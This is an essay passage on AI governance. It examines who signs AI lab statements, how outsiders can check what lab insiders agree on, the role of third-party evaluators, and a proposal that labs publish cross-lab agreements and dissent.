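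People well beyond safety teams have also signed recent statements. The July signatories included recruiters, salespeople, a labour economist at OpenAI and a content producer at Meta. Laura Weidinger of Google, one of the first 20 names, objected to a "mindless race" without assurances that AI would serve the public interest, which is close to what the critics want. But nearly all the signatories worked for companies that build AI, and most were approving a text that others had written. People who might lose their jobs to AI, or find fake images of themselves online, had no part in the statement.

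### Who can check what insiders agree?

Outsiders often learn what insiders are discussing only when the insiders choose to tell them. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that when Altman endorsed a slower pace in September, he wrote that it had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic have since invited in outside evaluators, who should be able to see much more than the public can.

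Several third-party evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, come from the same networks as the labs' own researchers. This doesn't make them dishonest, and their technical skill partly depends on that background. They are well placed to check whether a lab has kept its promises, but they may be less likely to notice that the promises leave out a harm nobody in their circle worries about.

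People outside these networks can object in public, as the former Trump official David Sacks did when he warned that talk of pacing might be "just another bid for regulatory capture". Customers can sue, as some did that month. Neither option gives the people affected a say before the labs act, and a competition lawsuit is a clumsy way to argue about safety.

Only employers and governments can reliably correct a bad decision. The London participants wanted official bodies to get early access to models that might help with biological weapons, so that developers wouldn't judge that risk alone. Casper and Mindermann add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and ways to hold developers to account. Governments also overlook some problems, and no single government can overrule an informal agreement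 between labs in two countries.

A modest improvement would be for labs to publish what their researchers agree on across labs, such as a shared threshold for a dangerous capability, along with the reasons and any dissent. Researchers could still talk frankly in private, and people outside the network would have specific positions to challenge.
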